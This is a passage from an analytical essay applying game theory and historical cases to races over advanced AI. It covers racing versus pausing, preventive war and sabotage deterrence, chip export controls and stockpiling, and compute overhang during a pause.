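The cancellation requires both sides to be equally careful. Suppose a laboratory believes its own system has an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's has a 70% chance. With a disaster cost of 20, letting the rival go first is now worth −6, and the advantage of deploying first grows from 1.4 to 3.4. Tan calls the extra 2 the saviour premium. It doubles if the cost of disaster doubles, so the laboratory that fears disaster most may be in the greatest hurry. In this example, it would deploy even if the prize were worth nothing.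 If each laboratory believes it is the safer one, both have this motive, although at most one can be right.

It also matters that the winner takes the whole prize. If the loser were sure of getting about 44% of it, neither side would want to deploy until deploying was worthwhile for the two of them together. In the first row, that requires a prize of 11.25.

### A leader that pauses while its rival races

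Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) ask in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* when a moratorium on superintelligence would be in a state's own interest. In their model, two states each choose once between racing and pausing. A winner that raced has a 15% chance of losing control of its system, which would harm both states, while a winner that paused has a safe system. But racing improves a state's chance of beating a rival that pauses.

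The cost of losing control, measured against the value of winning safely, determines what the states do. Roussel and colleagues' formulas give the following outcomes when the loser gets nothing and chance plays a fairly small part in who wins:

| Cost of losing control | If the states are level | If one state has an 88% chance of winning at equal speed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Both race | Both race |
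| 3 | Both race or both pause | The frontrunner pauses and the laggard races |
| 5 | Both race or both pause | Both pause |
| 10 | Both pause | Both pause |

At a cost of 3, a state in a level contest will pause only if it trusts its rival to do the same. Roussel and colleagues argue that diplomacy could help most in this situation. At the same cost, a frontrunner pauses even though it knows the laggard will race. Pausing lowers its chance of winning from 88% to 62%, but it also lowers the overall risk of losing control from 15% to less than 6%, because the winner will probably be the state that took precautions.

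Restraint is easier when the winner is harder to predict, because cutting corners then gives a state less of an advantage. If the element of chance doubles, a joint pause between two evenly matched states becomes stable once the harm from a disaster reaches about 0.8, instead of 1.6. Restraint is also easier when the winner gains a smaller advantage.

The model's "moratorium" amounts to slower, more careful development. A state that pauses can still win, and if both pause, one of them still builds superintelligence safely. The frontrunner in the table slows down with the benefit of a head start, but a complete halt would let the laggard catch up and pass it. The model also uses the same figure, 15%, for the danger of racing and the handicap from pausing, so it cannot represent a shortcut that saves a lot of time at little risk.

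Roussel and colleagues believe that governments increasingly see loss of control as harmful, and they cite open letters, opinion polls and the AI safety institutes that several countries have founded since 2023. These are signs of concern, but they do not show how any government would weigh a disaster against losing the race, and Roussel and colleagues themselves say that competition still dominates.

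### Why the conclusions differ

Tan's result would change if restraint made the eventual system safer. In the example, the rival deploys a system just as dangerous as the one the first laboratory held back, but Tan also assumes that more research time makes a system safer. Suppose that one laboratory's restraint delays deployment until the chance of a safe outcome has risen from 80% to 90%. Letting the rival go first then gives an expected loss of 2, compared with 2.6 for deploying now. If the disaster is twice as bad, these figures become 4 and 6.6. The size of the disaster no longer cancels out, and a worse disaster strengthens the case for waiting. The choice therefore depends mainly on whether holding back gains time for safety work or only lets the rival deploy an equally dangerous system.

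Each side's choice also depends on what it expects the other to do. Neither of Tan's rivals would deploy if it were sure that the other would not, since 0 is better than −2.6. Tan acknowledges that Abraham, Kavner and Moon found restraint to be stable in a related model if the loss from a disaster exceeds the first mover's gain, but replies that their model describes a choice made before the race begins. Once the race is under way, Tan argues, each side must expect the other to press on. But Fudenberg and Koh's firms are already racing when they decide whether to slow down, and pacing can still be an equilibrium. A leader there can accept being caught because the two firms then have equal positions in a continuing business. In Tan's model, the side that comes second loses almost everything, so the rivals have no later period in which to reward each other's restraint.

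Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, reach a conclusion between the two. Above a critical market size, firms in their model race even though reaching artificial general intelligence first has a negative expected value, because, much as in Tan's argument, a disaster hits a firm whether or not it takes part. But these firms also choose how to divide their resources between speed and safety, so they can adjust to one another. According to the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, a firm that credibly commits to a slower, safer approach leads its competitors to slow down too, which can leave all of them better off.

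A leader's example may achieve little, however. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, calculates its effect with three laboratories. When all three race, each puts half of its compute into capability research and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. If one cuts its share almost to zero, the other two each reduce theirs to 35%, and the risk falls to 57%. A rule that bound all three to the same low share would cut the risk to 6%, so one laboratory's restraint achieves only 27% of the reduction that the rule would. Milder restraint achieves a similar proportion.

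Rivals may respond to a slowdown by speeding up. In Gan's model, they respond to a small slowdown by slowing down too only if the prize for winning is large enough. With three laboratories, the prize must be worth more than three times what each has at stake apart from it.

The risk levels in this scenario are assumptions. Gan takes the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and sets the strength of competition so that racing laboratories choose a 50% share. Each laboratory also picks one research share for the whole period, so none can slow down on condition that the others follow. Such conditional slowdowns make pacing possible in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*. Laboratories that could observe and respond to one another might achieve more than 27%.

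The two models also differ in where the danger comes from. In Gan's, every laboratory's research adds to it, so a laboratory that stops removes only its own share. In Fudenberg and Koh's, only the most advanced system is dangerous, so a leader that stays on the safety threshold removes all of the danger until its rival overtakes it. Fudenberg and Koh's assumption may be fair if the main risk is that the strongest system escapes human control. It fits poorly for dangers such as cyberattacks, which followers' weaker systems can also make possible.

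## Attacking before a rival overtakes

Slowing down, racing and deploying first are all things that a leader does with its own technology. A state that expects a rival to overtake it can also attack the rival's. In a preventive attack, the target need not be planning any attack of its own. The attacker fears what its rival could demand once it is stronger. (Political scientists keep the word "preemptive" for a strike on an enemy who seems about to strike first.)

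War between rational states is puzzling because it destroys things they could have divided. In an example from Delaney's *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, Strongland has an 80% chance of beating Weakville. If Weakville handed over about 80% of what they would fight for, both would avoid the cost of the war. James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) gives two main reasons states may fail to reach such a bargain. Each state knows things about its own strength and resolve that the other does not, and has a reason to misrepresent them. Even without secrets, they may face the same commitment problem as the two laboratories.

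### When a declining state prefers war now

Suppose two states divide something worth 1 unit a year, such as the income from a disputed region. If they fought a war, the winner would take all of it permanently. One state is in decline, and its chance of winning falls from w₁ this year to w₂ from next year on. A war would cost it k a year from the time it fought. With a discount factor δ of 0.9, 1 unit a year forever is worth 10 units today.

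Fighting now is worth (w₁ − k)/(1 − δ) to the declining state. The rising state can try to buy peace, but the most it can give this year is the whole unit. From next year it will give only what the declining state could then get by fighting, since it has no reason to give more. The best bargain that the declining state can believe in is therefore worth 1 + δ(w₂ − k)/(1 − δ). War now is better if

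w₁ − δw₂ > (1 − δ)(1 + k)

Let w₁ be 0.70 and k be 0.2:

| Chance of winning from next year (w₂) | War now | Best credible bargain | w₁ − δw₂ | (1 − δ)(1 + k) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5.0 | 3.7 | 0.25 | 0.12 |
| 0.68 | 5.0 | 5.3 | 0.088 | 0.12 |

The declining state attacks if its chance of winning is about to fall to 0.50, even though its rival would give up everything this year to stop it. If the chance will fall only to 0.68, the two states can make a deal. The threshold is about 0.64.

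Fearon writes the condition in terms of the rising state's chances and assumes that war has a single cost, at the start. A one-time cost of 2 units is equivalent to 0.2 a year forever, and with that substitution his condition is the same as this one.

Both states would gain if the rising one could commit to future payments. A payment of 0.6 every year would be worth 6 to the declining state, which is more than it expects from war. The rising state would keep 4, while war would leave it with 1 if it bore the same costs. But the declining state knows that next year the rising state could get away with paying 0.3.

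Robert Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) traces several kinds of war to large and rapid shifts in power of this sort. The speed of the shift matters as much as its size. Suppose two states divide one unit of benefits each year, and the declining state's chance of winning a war falls from 0.70 to 0.50 in four yearly steps of 0.05. The rising state can keep the peace by handing over 95% of the first year's unit, 90% of the second's, 85% of the third's and 80% of the fourth's. If the whole fall came in one year, it would have to hand over 2.3 units at once, more than the one unit available.

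War is more likely when the declining state is patient. If δ were below about 0.71, it would take this year's unit and accept being weak later. Higher costs of fighting make war less likely, and once k reaches 0.6, fighting is worth no more than the single unit on offer.

Sabotage may harm the declining state less than war would. If it delays the rival's rise by a year, the state can still get 5 units by fighting next year, instead of 3. The extra 2 units are worth 1.8 today, so the state would accept total losses from sabotage of anything below 1.8 units, including losses from the rival's retaliation.

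### Preventive war among students

In *Preventive Wars*, Abbink, Dong and Huang (2022) turned this reasoning into a game for 470 students in Nanjing. The students played 20 rounds in pairs, with one player rising and the other declining. In each of two stages, the rising player offered the other a share of 10 tokens, and the declining player could accept or fight. A fight cost each of them 5 tokens, and the winner took the 20 tokens from both stages. The declining player had an 80% chance of winning in the first stage but only 30% in the second.

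Fighting at once was therefore worth 20 × 0.8 − 5 = 11 tokens on average. The rising player could give at most 10 in the first stage and had no reason to give anything in the second. If both players cared only about their average winnings, the declining player would always fight at once. In fact 56.6% did. Six other versions each changed one condition:

| Version | Prediction | Fights in the first stage |
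|---|---|---|
| Basic game | War | 56.6% |
| First-stage chance of winning is 70% | Peace | 41.0% |
| Rising player's second offer is binding | Peace | 44.3% |
| Players can chat before each round | War | 28.9% |
| Same pair plays all 20 rounds | War | 37.4% |
| Fighting costs 9 tokens | Peace | 26.8% |
| Fighting costs 1 token | War | 71.8% |

Binding offers made surprisingly little difference, partly because in 42% of cases rising players offered less than 11 tokens in total, which was less than the declining player could expect from fighting. But even when they offered 11 or more, about a third of declining players fought.

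Chat prevented more fights, although nothing players said in it was binding. Many pairs who could chat agreed on an equal split, with either all 10 tokens paid in the first stage or 5 in each. An offer of 5 tokens in the first stage led to a fight 31% of the time with chat, compared with 66% in the basic game. Players who accepted this offer were trusting the other player to pay the remaining 5 in the second stage.

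The cost of fighting had the largest effect. When fighting cost 9 tokens and the rising player offered all 10, only 8% of declining players fought. When it cost 1 token, 65% fought despite the same offer.

The peaceful 43% in the basic game may not have overcome the commitment problem, because someone who dislikes risk could reasonably prefer a certain 10 tokens to a gamble worth 11 on average. The students also earned only about $10 each. The direction of the effects is better evidence than their size. It fits an earlier experiment by Tingley (2011), which Abbink and colleagues cite, where giving the future more weight led to more preventive wars.

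### The American nuclear monopoly

From August 1945 to August 1949, the United States was the only state with nuclear weapons. Its officials knew that the Soviet Union would eventually build them too. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, thought that might take as long as 20 years, while leading scientists expected it within about five.

Some Americans wanted to attack first. Groves wrote in a January 1946 memorandum that a ruthlessly realistic United States would destroy any unfriendly country's capacity to make atomic weapons before that country became a threat. The British philosopher Bertrand Russell suggested threatening the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international control of atomic energy. President Truman never ordered an attack, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949.

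The United States had a large but temporary lead, which seems to be when a declining state should attack. One explanation for its restraint is that an attack would probably have failed. It had about 9 bombs in 1946, 13 in 1947 and 50 in 1948. In May 1949 a military committee under General Hubert Harmon examined a plan to bomb 70 Soviet cities and concluded that it would cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30% to 40% but would not by itself force a surrender or stop the Soviet army from advancing into Western Europe. In the terms of the model, w₁ was much lower than the word "monopoly" suggests, and k included the possible loss of Western Europe. Stalin does not seem to have been very frightened either, since he blockaded West Berlin during the monopoly.

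American officials also misjudged how much time they had. In July 1949 the CIA estimated that the Soviet Union would most likely have a bomb in mid-1953, and in mid-1950 at the earliest. The United States learned of the Soviet test only afterwards, when its aircraft picked up radioactive debris. A state that expects to be just as strong next year can safely put off the decision to fight only if it can see when its advantage will end.

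The West's position also seemed likely to improve in other ways. Containment was based on the expectation that Western Europe would recover and that the Soviet system would weaken from within. An official who believed this had less reason to fear a Soviet bomb, because the overall balance of power might not shift much.

Moral objections mattered too. National Security Council paper 68, written in April 1950, rejected preventive war both because an attack was unlikely to be decisive and because many Americans would find it repugnant. That September, Truman called such a war a weapon of dictators, and the Air Force suspended General Orvil Anderson after he told a reporter that he could destroy the Soviet atomic sites within a week if ordered to.

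A shortage of bombs and a mistaken forecast cannot fully explain why the United States held back. By 1953 it had more than 1,000 nuclear weapons, the Soviet Union had roughly a hundred, and the Soviet arsenal was clearly going to grow, yet the United States still did not attack. The danger to Western Europe and the moral objections both remained, and this single case cannot show which mattered more. The moral objections might be weaker in a conflict over AI, because sabotaging a data centre would kill far fewer people than bombing 70 cities.

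### Leaders and followers in AI

Both sides in an AI race can see themselves as the declining state. The leader may expect to lose its advantage, while the follower may be able to defend itself today but not after its rival gains a decisive strategic advantage.

Suppose a leader's chance of winning a war would fall from 0.9 to 0.5 if its rival caught up, and a follower's chance would fall from 0.4 to 0 if the leader pulled away. Each would lose 0.4 in its chance of winning. But with δ at 0.9, the leader would attack at any yearly cost k below 0.8, and the follower only below 0.3. The leader would accept a higher cost because it is more likely to win.

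Burdette and Demelash (2025) reach a similar conclusion in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They examine three scenarios involving artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a broad range of tasks. They consider war unlikely, but more likely to be started to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one.

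Their RAND study uses four variables, which Clark (2025) quotes in *Import AI 430*: the kind of power shift that leaders expect, how well preventive action would work, what losses it would bring, and whether conflict with the rival seems inevitable anyway. The first three correspond roughly to the terms of the inequality. The inequality leaves out the fourth because it assumes that the rising state will take whatever its strength allows.

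The fourth variable brings back doubt about the rival's aims. Suppose the state whose chance of winning falls from 0.70 to 0.50 now receives 0.7 units a year. A friendly rival would let it keep that amount, while a greedy one would cut it to 0.3 from next year. The state then prefers war only if it thinks its rival is more than about 56% likely to be greedy.

According to the RAND study, the danger is greatest when leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they expect the change to be fast and the first mover's lead to last. Clark sees this as awkward for people who advise governments, because explaining how powerful AI might become could make an attack more likely. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports a similar pattern in RAND's own exercises, where participants who thought AGI would favour the first mover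 wanted a more aggressive response that would have required bypassing the US government's usual procedures.

The idea has since reached public debate in Washington. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), proposed that the US government consider military strikes on Chinese data centres if China were about to achieve AGI first. *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026), from the OECD's monitor of AI hazards, recorded wide criticism of the proposal as reckless.

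Delaney is more worried about the state that is behind. He thinks a country that develops superintelligence alone is more likely than not to gain a decisive strategic advantage. A rival might be happy to let that happen if the country could guarantee to share the benefits, but without a guarantee, the rival might prefer even a very dangerous war to submission. Secrecy makes bargaining harder still, because satellites can reveal the size of a data centre but not which algorithms run in it. Delaney suggests that AI might one day detect lies well enough for leaders to prove that they mean to keep a treaty.

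His readers were less alarmed. One, who had studied the question earlier that year, put the chance of a decisive advantage below 10%. Another expected other governments to see superintelligence mainly as a commercial product whose military uses would become clear only gradually. Chinese leaders may also see less reason to attack than American strategists expect. Delaney notes in his essay on deterrence that influential people in China seem more sceptical than their American counterparts that today's language models will lead to superintelligence.

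### Whether nuclear deterrence would survive

Fearon himself doubts that AI could shift power so far, in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025). He argues that to escape nuclear retaliation, a state with AGI would have to find and destroy its rival's submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden warheads almost simultaneously. Thousands of steps would have to go right, and nobody could rehearse the whole operation. The rival could respond with decoys, or by disconnecting its command systems from outside networks. Even a perfect missile shield would not prevent retaliation, because the rival could smuggle small nuclear devices into the attacker's cities.

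Fearon compares conventional war to a wrestling match, in which the stronger side can throw the weaker. He compares a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction, which goes to the side willing to run the greater risk of nuclear war. That is why North Korea is fairly safe from invasion despite its tiny economy. On this view, a country that lost the AI race would keep much of its bargaining power, and attacking a nuclear-armed rival would remain extremely dangerous. Both make preventive war less attractive.

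He does not consider the danger negligible. If AI made a disarming strike somewhat more likely to succeed, each side might fear in a crisis that the other was about to try one. The measures states would take to restore their deterrent could also be risky.

Leaders' beliefs may matter more than whether Fearon is right. In the same volume, Karl Mueller argues that the risk of attack depends on what decision-makers expect AI to do. A government that wrongly believed superintelligence would disarm it could still attack. But Mueller also thinks that China might be content to let American companies reach AGI first, then steal or copy what they had learned and try to put the technology to better use. In that case, an attack would destroy the research that China hoped to exploit.

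### Sabotage as a deterrent

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang want to use the fear of preventive attack to keep states from racing. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Rivals would preventively sabotage any state that made an aggressive bid to dominate AI alone, as Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr describe it in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (2025).

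The proposal may offer a way around the commitment problem. In Fearon's 1995 model, the rising state cannot avoid growing stronger, and nobody can trust it afterwards. But a state can stop a project to build superintelligence. If the threat of sabotage persuades it to stop, its rivals no longer need to trust its promises about how it would use superintelligence, though they still need a way to verify that it has stopped.

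In nuclear deterrence, a state threatens to retaliate after an attack that everyone can see. Under MAIM, it has to act earlier, based on its judgement of how close its rival is to superintelligence. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, which builds on an earlier RAND critique, doubts that intelligence about a rival's progress would be good enough to justify starting a war, and adds that there is no obvious point at which to attack. The United States and China also could not hit hundreds of AI-related targets in each other's homelands without nuclear weapons.

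A cyberattack would be easier to carry out, so the threat of one is more believable. But one that delayed a project by only a few weeks might provoke retaliation without changing who finished first. Low costs can also make attacks more common, as they did among the students in Nanjing. A state that expects sabotage also has a reason to hide its project or finish it sooner.

Defending against such attacks is difficult. An attacker could choose among chip factories, power lines, software and researchers, so Mueller warns that protecting only some of them may achieve little. Protecting everything would be expensive and could slow the defending state's own progress. A threat to retaliate should discourage a large missile strike, but it is less convincing against subtle sabotage that any of several states might have carried out.

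*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes that the United States concentrate on surviving the transition to AGI. The country would make its AI industry more resilient and prepare to counter new AI-enabled weapons, but it would not need to win the race or hold anyone else back. If the strategy succeeded, both the United States and China would have less reason to attack preventively, because the United States would have less to fear from a Chinese breakthrough and China would have less to gain from sabotage.

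### A race that may defeat its own purpose

Advocates of an American project to build superintelligence, modelled on the Manhattan Project that produced the atomic bomb, argue that the first state to succeed will gain a decisive military advantage. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) accepts this for the sake of argument and argues that, if other states understand the stakes, China and Russia have a strong reason to attack the American project before it succeeds.

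Katzke and Futerman see three ways in which the United States might race without a serious risk of war. Its rivals might not realise what superintelligence would mean, but then the United States would have nobody to race against. It might keep the project secret, but the data centres and electricity use would be hard to hide. Or China might expect to win, but then the race would have to be so close that neither side had time for safety. China could also keep up by stealing American research, but preventing the theft would give it more reason to attack.

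Winning might not make the United States safe either. A system that could defeat every other military could also defeat the American military if people lost control of it. Gaining such a large advantage would probably require very rapid progress, which would leave little time to learn how to control the system. Even if people kept control, the few who had it could overpower the rest of the country and end the democracy that the race was meant to protect.

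For these reasons, Katzke and Futerman describe the race as a trust dilemma, in which each state would rather hold back if it expected the other to do the same. They illustrate it with these values for one state:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| State holds back | 10 | 0 |
| State races | 2 | 1 |

With these numbers, a state should hold back if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will also hold back. Verification could therefore be enough even if it is far from perfect.

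In another example, restraint requires much more trust. The United States believes that building superintelligence carries a 10% chance of losing control of it. It also believes that if it does not build superintelligence, there is a 20% chance that China will, which it considers just as bad. It therefore races, and would hold back only if it were more than 90% sure that China would not build it.

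The required level of trust falls from 90% to 11% mainly because racing turns out far worse in the table. Katzke and Futerman would add the risks of war and of a seizure of power at home to the 10% chance of losing control. If these risks totaled 60%, the United States would need to be only 40% sure that China would hold back too. Their case for restraint depends on governments believing that racing is about that dangerous. RAND's *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* instead uses a model in which each state does better by racing whatever its rival does, so trust alone would not stop either of them.

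## Whether the domino effect applies to compute and capability

A leader may hurry because it fears a rival's strength or carelessness, even without a domino effect. In Harstad's model, the domino effect depends on what each party expects later parties to do with the forest it leaves standing. An AI leader is in a similar position only if its restraint leaves something that a successor can use up or destroy.

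The domino effect could apply to compute, the chips and data-centre capacity that companies need to train and run AI systems, or to capability, meaning what the systems can do. Harstad writes that the model can also describe oil and coal, but none of the works discussed here extends it to AI. The comparison below is therefore new and untested.

| Assumption | Forest | Compute | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
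| Successors inherit a stock | The trees still standing | A rival inherits no chips, but a new management does | Dangerous thresholds that nobody has crossed |
| Use is irreversible | Cleared land stays farmland | An hour of computing is gone once it passes, but using it takes nothing from next month | Nobody can recall a published model or a discovery |
| Whoever exploits gets a private premium | The governing party spends revenue on perks | The user keeps the results | Large if the first user's advantage locks in, small if others soon copy it |
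| Leaving the stock alone has value | Every party gains from standing forest | Almost none | Time to prepare for the danger |
| The leader may lose control | Elections | Contracts end, and governments cut off supply | Rivals catch up |

### Computing time does not keep

Computing time that nobody uses is lost, whereas a tree that nobody fells this year is still there next year. A laboratory's successor therefore gets the same amount of computing time whether the laboratory cautiously switches off half its chips for a year or runs them all day and night.

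Computing time therefore behaves like a resource that recovers completely between periods. Harstad finds that such a resource creates no dynamic link between governments, so the slope of the best reply and the multiplier µ are both zero for computing time. The link weakens gradually as recovery increases. His equations imply that if half of the cleared forest grew back and parties cleared at the same rate as before, the slope would fall by half, from 0.69 to about 0.35 with the Brazilian numbers, and µ would fall from 2.2 to about 0.5.

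Chips carry over from one year to the next, but they stay at the frontier for only a few years. Epoch AI looked at five chip designs, starting with Nvidia's V100, that developers had stopped using to train the largest models. The median time from a design's release to the last such model trained on it was 3.9 years, with a range of 2.3 to 4.5. Leaving chips idle for six months would waste about an eighth of that median.

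Chips can do other work for longer. Goedecke cites Google's statement that it still runs eight-year-old chips at full load, and a statement by the head of Amazon's cloud business that it has never retired a server with Nvidia's A100, a chip from 2020. But the big cloud companies write chips off over only five or six years, and a critic quoted in Fortune (2026) thinks their economic life is much shorter. Clapham (2025) reports in *Amazon's AI Reality Check* that Amazon reduced its estimate for some servers from six years to five, citing faster technological progress.

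Old chips do not always lose value, however. Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* (December 2025) took low rental prices as a sign of weak demand for used chips. But by October 2026, renting an H100, a chip from the generation after the A100, cost 35% more than in January, and renting the newer H200 cost 160% more, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*. Some analysts think the rise may partly reflect tight credit, as Sing Tao Daily (2026) noted in November. Higher rents make restraint more expensive because the owner of an idle chip forgoes more income, but they do not make the unused hours available to a successor.

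Even a large reserve of chips would soon matter little, because supply grows so fast. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI. If the total stock grows at the same rate, today's chips will make up 40% of it in a year and 16% in two. OpenAI's use has grown even faster, from the equivalent of an estimated 103,000 H100s at the end of 2023 to about 1.7 million two years later (Epoch AI, *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, 2026). If OpenAI had set aside every chip it was using at the end of 2023 for a successor, they would have provided computing power equal to 6% of what it was using by the end of 2025.

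A rival that takes the lead does not acquire the old leader's chips, and often the old leader never owned them. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Compute does not determine who leads. Anthropic was using about a third less compute than OpenAI at the end of 2025, but it took first place on Epoch AI's capabilities index the following June.

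Renting does give a laboratory one reason to hurry. If it turns down a data centre to go slowly, a rival may rent it instead. SpaceX's AI business owns Colossus 1, the largest AI data centre in the world in early 2025, but Epoch AI lists Anthropic as the user. This is ordinary competition for something scarce, because the laboratory is responding to what its rival would do with the capacity now, not to the chain of later leaders.

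Fear of losing an oil field can discourage drilling, because wells and pipelines take years to pay off. A laboratory that expected to lose its lead might hesitate to build its own data centres for the same reason. But a cloud company can rent its capacity to whichever laboratory leads next, so a change of leader is less of a risk to it. The laboratories still bear some of the risk, since OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026.

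A new management or a new government is the only kind of successor that inherits the chips. Leaving chips idle still gives that successor no extra computing power, but buying fewer chips leaves it less to misuse. A cautious leader that expects a reckless successor in its own company or country therefore has a reason to build fewer data centres, whereas a party in Harstad's forest model would respond to the same expectation by clearing more forest.

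### Stockpiling before export controls

Chip buyers can lose their permission to buy. The United States has restricted exports of advanced chips to China since 2022 and has tightened the rules several times. Permission to buy resembles a standing forest in that someone else can remove it, so a buyer that waits may no longer be able to buy.

Chinese chipmakers seem to have reasoned this way in 2023. China's imports of chipmaking equipment rose by 93% in the third quarter, and imports of lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, rose nearly fourfold, according to TechNode (2023). Such equipment takes six months to a year to arrive, so the buyers had placed many of the orders in 2022, probably because they expected Japan and the Netherlands to follow the American restrictions. SCMP's *China’s soaring Dutch imports signal stockpiling of ASML kit* reported that Dutch shipments to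 China rose by 29.5% in October, with new controls due in January. Total trade between China and the European Union was falling at the time, so a general boom cannot explain the increase.

The next large rush was for the H20, a chip Nvidia designed to comply with American rules. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent began preparing in 2024 for a possible ban and aimed to buy one million H20s, according to KrASIA's *ByteDance, Alibaba, and Tencent stockpile billions worth of Nvidia chips*. Chinese companies ordered at least $16 billion worth in the first three months of 2025, as Liu reported in *Nvidia Faces Dilemma After Chinese Firms Rush to Order $16 Billion*. The US government cut off shipments that April.

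Tom's Hardware's *Chinese tech giants boosted Nvidia GPU purchases by 4x to 6x* compares those orders with Nvidia's average sales in China the year before, about $4.27 billion a quarter. The comparison exaggerates the rush, because orders are not yet sales and demand for AI chips was growing anyway. If Chinese demand had grown 2.5-fold a year, like worldwide computing power, sales would have reached about $7 billion a quarter by early 2025. Fear of a ban might then account for the remaining $9 billion in orders. If Nvidia had filled every order, the extra chips would have replaced about four months of normal purchases.

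On 12 November 2026, Khaleej Times' *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* reported that Chinese companies were trying to reserve Nvidia chips in data centres abroad, and that traders were stockpiling restricted chips for sale in China. They feared that a scandal involving Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, would push Washington to restrict remote access. The US Commerce Department issued a rule restricting it on 16 November, according to Global Times' *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives*. The rule requires data centres to have a licence to rent more than a certain amount of computing power to Chinese clients.

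Reserving capacity in a foreign data centre gives less protection than stockpiling chips, since the data centre may have to turn Chinese customers away after a ban, while chips already in China keep working. Hindustan Times' *China’s AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips* quotes an analyst who expects the rule to end most Chinese laboratories' remote access. Bankers were already reconsidering whether to finance chips that a Singapore company planned to use for ByteDance.

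All these buyers acted early because of what they expected someone else to do later. They feared strictness rather than the greed that Harstad's identical parties fear, so they are more like landowners who clear forest before a stricter government takes office. Harstad's extension with two different parties allows for this, and its multiplier can be negative.

Export controls may therefore achieve less when buyers expect them. In the H20 example, the difference would be about four months of purchases. This gives governments a reason to tighten the rules without warning, which in turn gives buyers a reason to keep a stockpile at all times.

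A domino effect could still arise if stockpiling itself led to stricter rules. The Korea Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs* (2026) recounts that many Chinese companies turned to renting chips abroad after Washington stopped them from ordering through foreign affiliates in 2023. Three years later, Washington restricted renting too. A company that expects the authorities to close each new route has a reason to use it heavily while it is open, and heavy use may make them close it sooner. The events of November suggest this effect is small, because the scandal seems to have hastened the new rule more than the amount of renting did.

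Controls also affect how secure the American lead is. About 72% of the AI compute that companies have installed since 2022 is in the United States and about 10% is in China, including chips that China makes itself, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, cites a CNBC report that the restrictions could widen the gap between the two countries' models through 2027. A longer American lead raises the United States' retention probability p and so gives it less reason to preempt China, but it does not make an American laboratory's position more secure against other American laboratories.

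In the longer run, the controls may have the opposite effect. Alibaba is training its next models on its own chips, and DeepSeek is reportedly training its next flagship model on Huawei's. If these efforts succeed, Washington will have less power to slow China down, and American leaders may come to think they should use their advantage before it disappears.

### What piles up during a pause

One argument against pausing AI development is that chip factories would keep running, so when the pause ended, developers could immediately train much larger models and capability would jump. People call this unused potential a compute overhang.

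Chips can accumulate during a pause, although unused computing hours cannot be saved for later. If the stock of chips keeps growing by a factor of 2.5 each year, the largest training run it allows will be 2.5 times as large after a one-year pause and about six times as large after two years.

The real overhang would probably be smaller. In 2025, OpenAI used roughly half its compute for research and training and half to serve users. If a pause halved chip purchases by ending those made for research and training, the stock of chips would grow to 1.75 times its size in a year instead of 2.5 times. Developers would also lack the knowledge to make full use of the chips. Most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went into experiments rather than final training runs, and if a pause stopped the experiments, developers would not have the results when it ended.

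Even a complete catch-up would only bring capability to where it would have been without the pause. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh assume that firms never develop faster than full speed, so their model has no overhang, but one is easy to add. Suppose two firms at the safety threshold pause for one unit of time, while safety advances by half a unit, and then make up all the lost progress at once. They end up half a unit above the threshold, where racing would have put them, but without the 80% chance of disaster they would have faced by racing during that time.

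The jump would be more dangerous if people learned to handle each generation of models by using the one before, because they would face a much stronger model without that practice. Fudenberg and Koh's calculation leaves this out, because the risk in their model depends on how far capability is above the threshold, not on how suddenly it got there.

An overhang also makes compute somewhat more like a forest, because whoever ends the pause first can use what has piled up. The private premium Δ grows as the pause continues, so a developer that expects a rival to break the pause next year has a stronger reason to break it this year. After six months the multiplier should still be small, since the largest possible training run has grown by a factor of at most 1.6. After three years that factor could be almost 16, and the multiplier might be large.

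A pause could begin with everyone content to wait and become unstable later, even if nobody had become less cautious. This differs from the danger that a rival will cheat from the start.

### Thresholds that any leader can cross

Leaders in AI do not deplete capability by using it, because a training method that worked for one laboratory works just as well for the next. But any leader can end some conditions that its successors would otherwise inherit, such as the absence of a published model that can guide an amateur through making a dangerous virus. Once someone publishes such a model, no later leader can undo the release.

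Harstad's notation can describe such a threshold, except that crossing is all or nothing, whereas a party can clear just 2% of a forest. Suppose crossing is worth A₁ = 4 to the leader, and the leader gets b = 1 for each year that nobody crosses, perhaps because safety researchers use the time well. With a discount factor δ of 0.9, those yearly benefits are worth 10 if they last forever, so a leader that trusted its successors not to cross would never cross.

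Now suppose that in any year when a rival leads, it crosses with probability y. The yearly chance that a rival both leads and crosses is then z = (1 − p)y. If A₀ is what today's leader gets when a rival crosses first, restraint is worth

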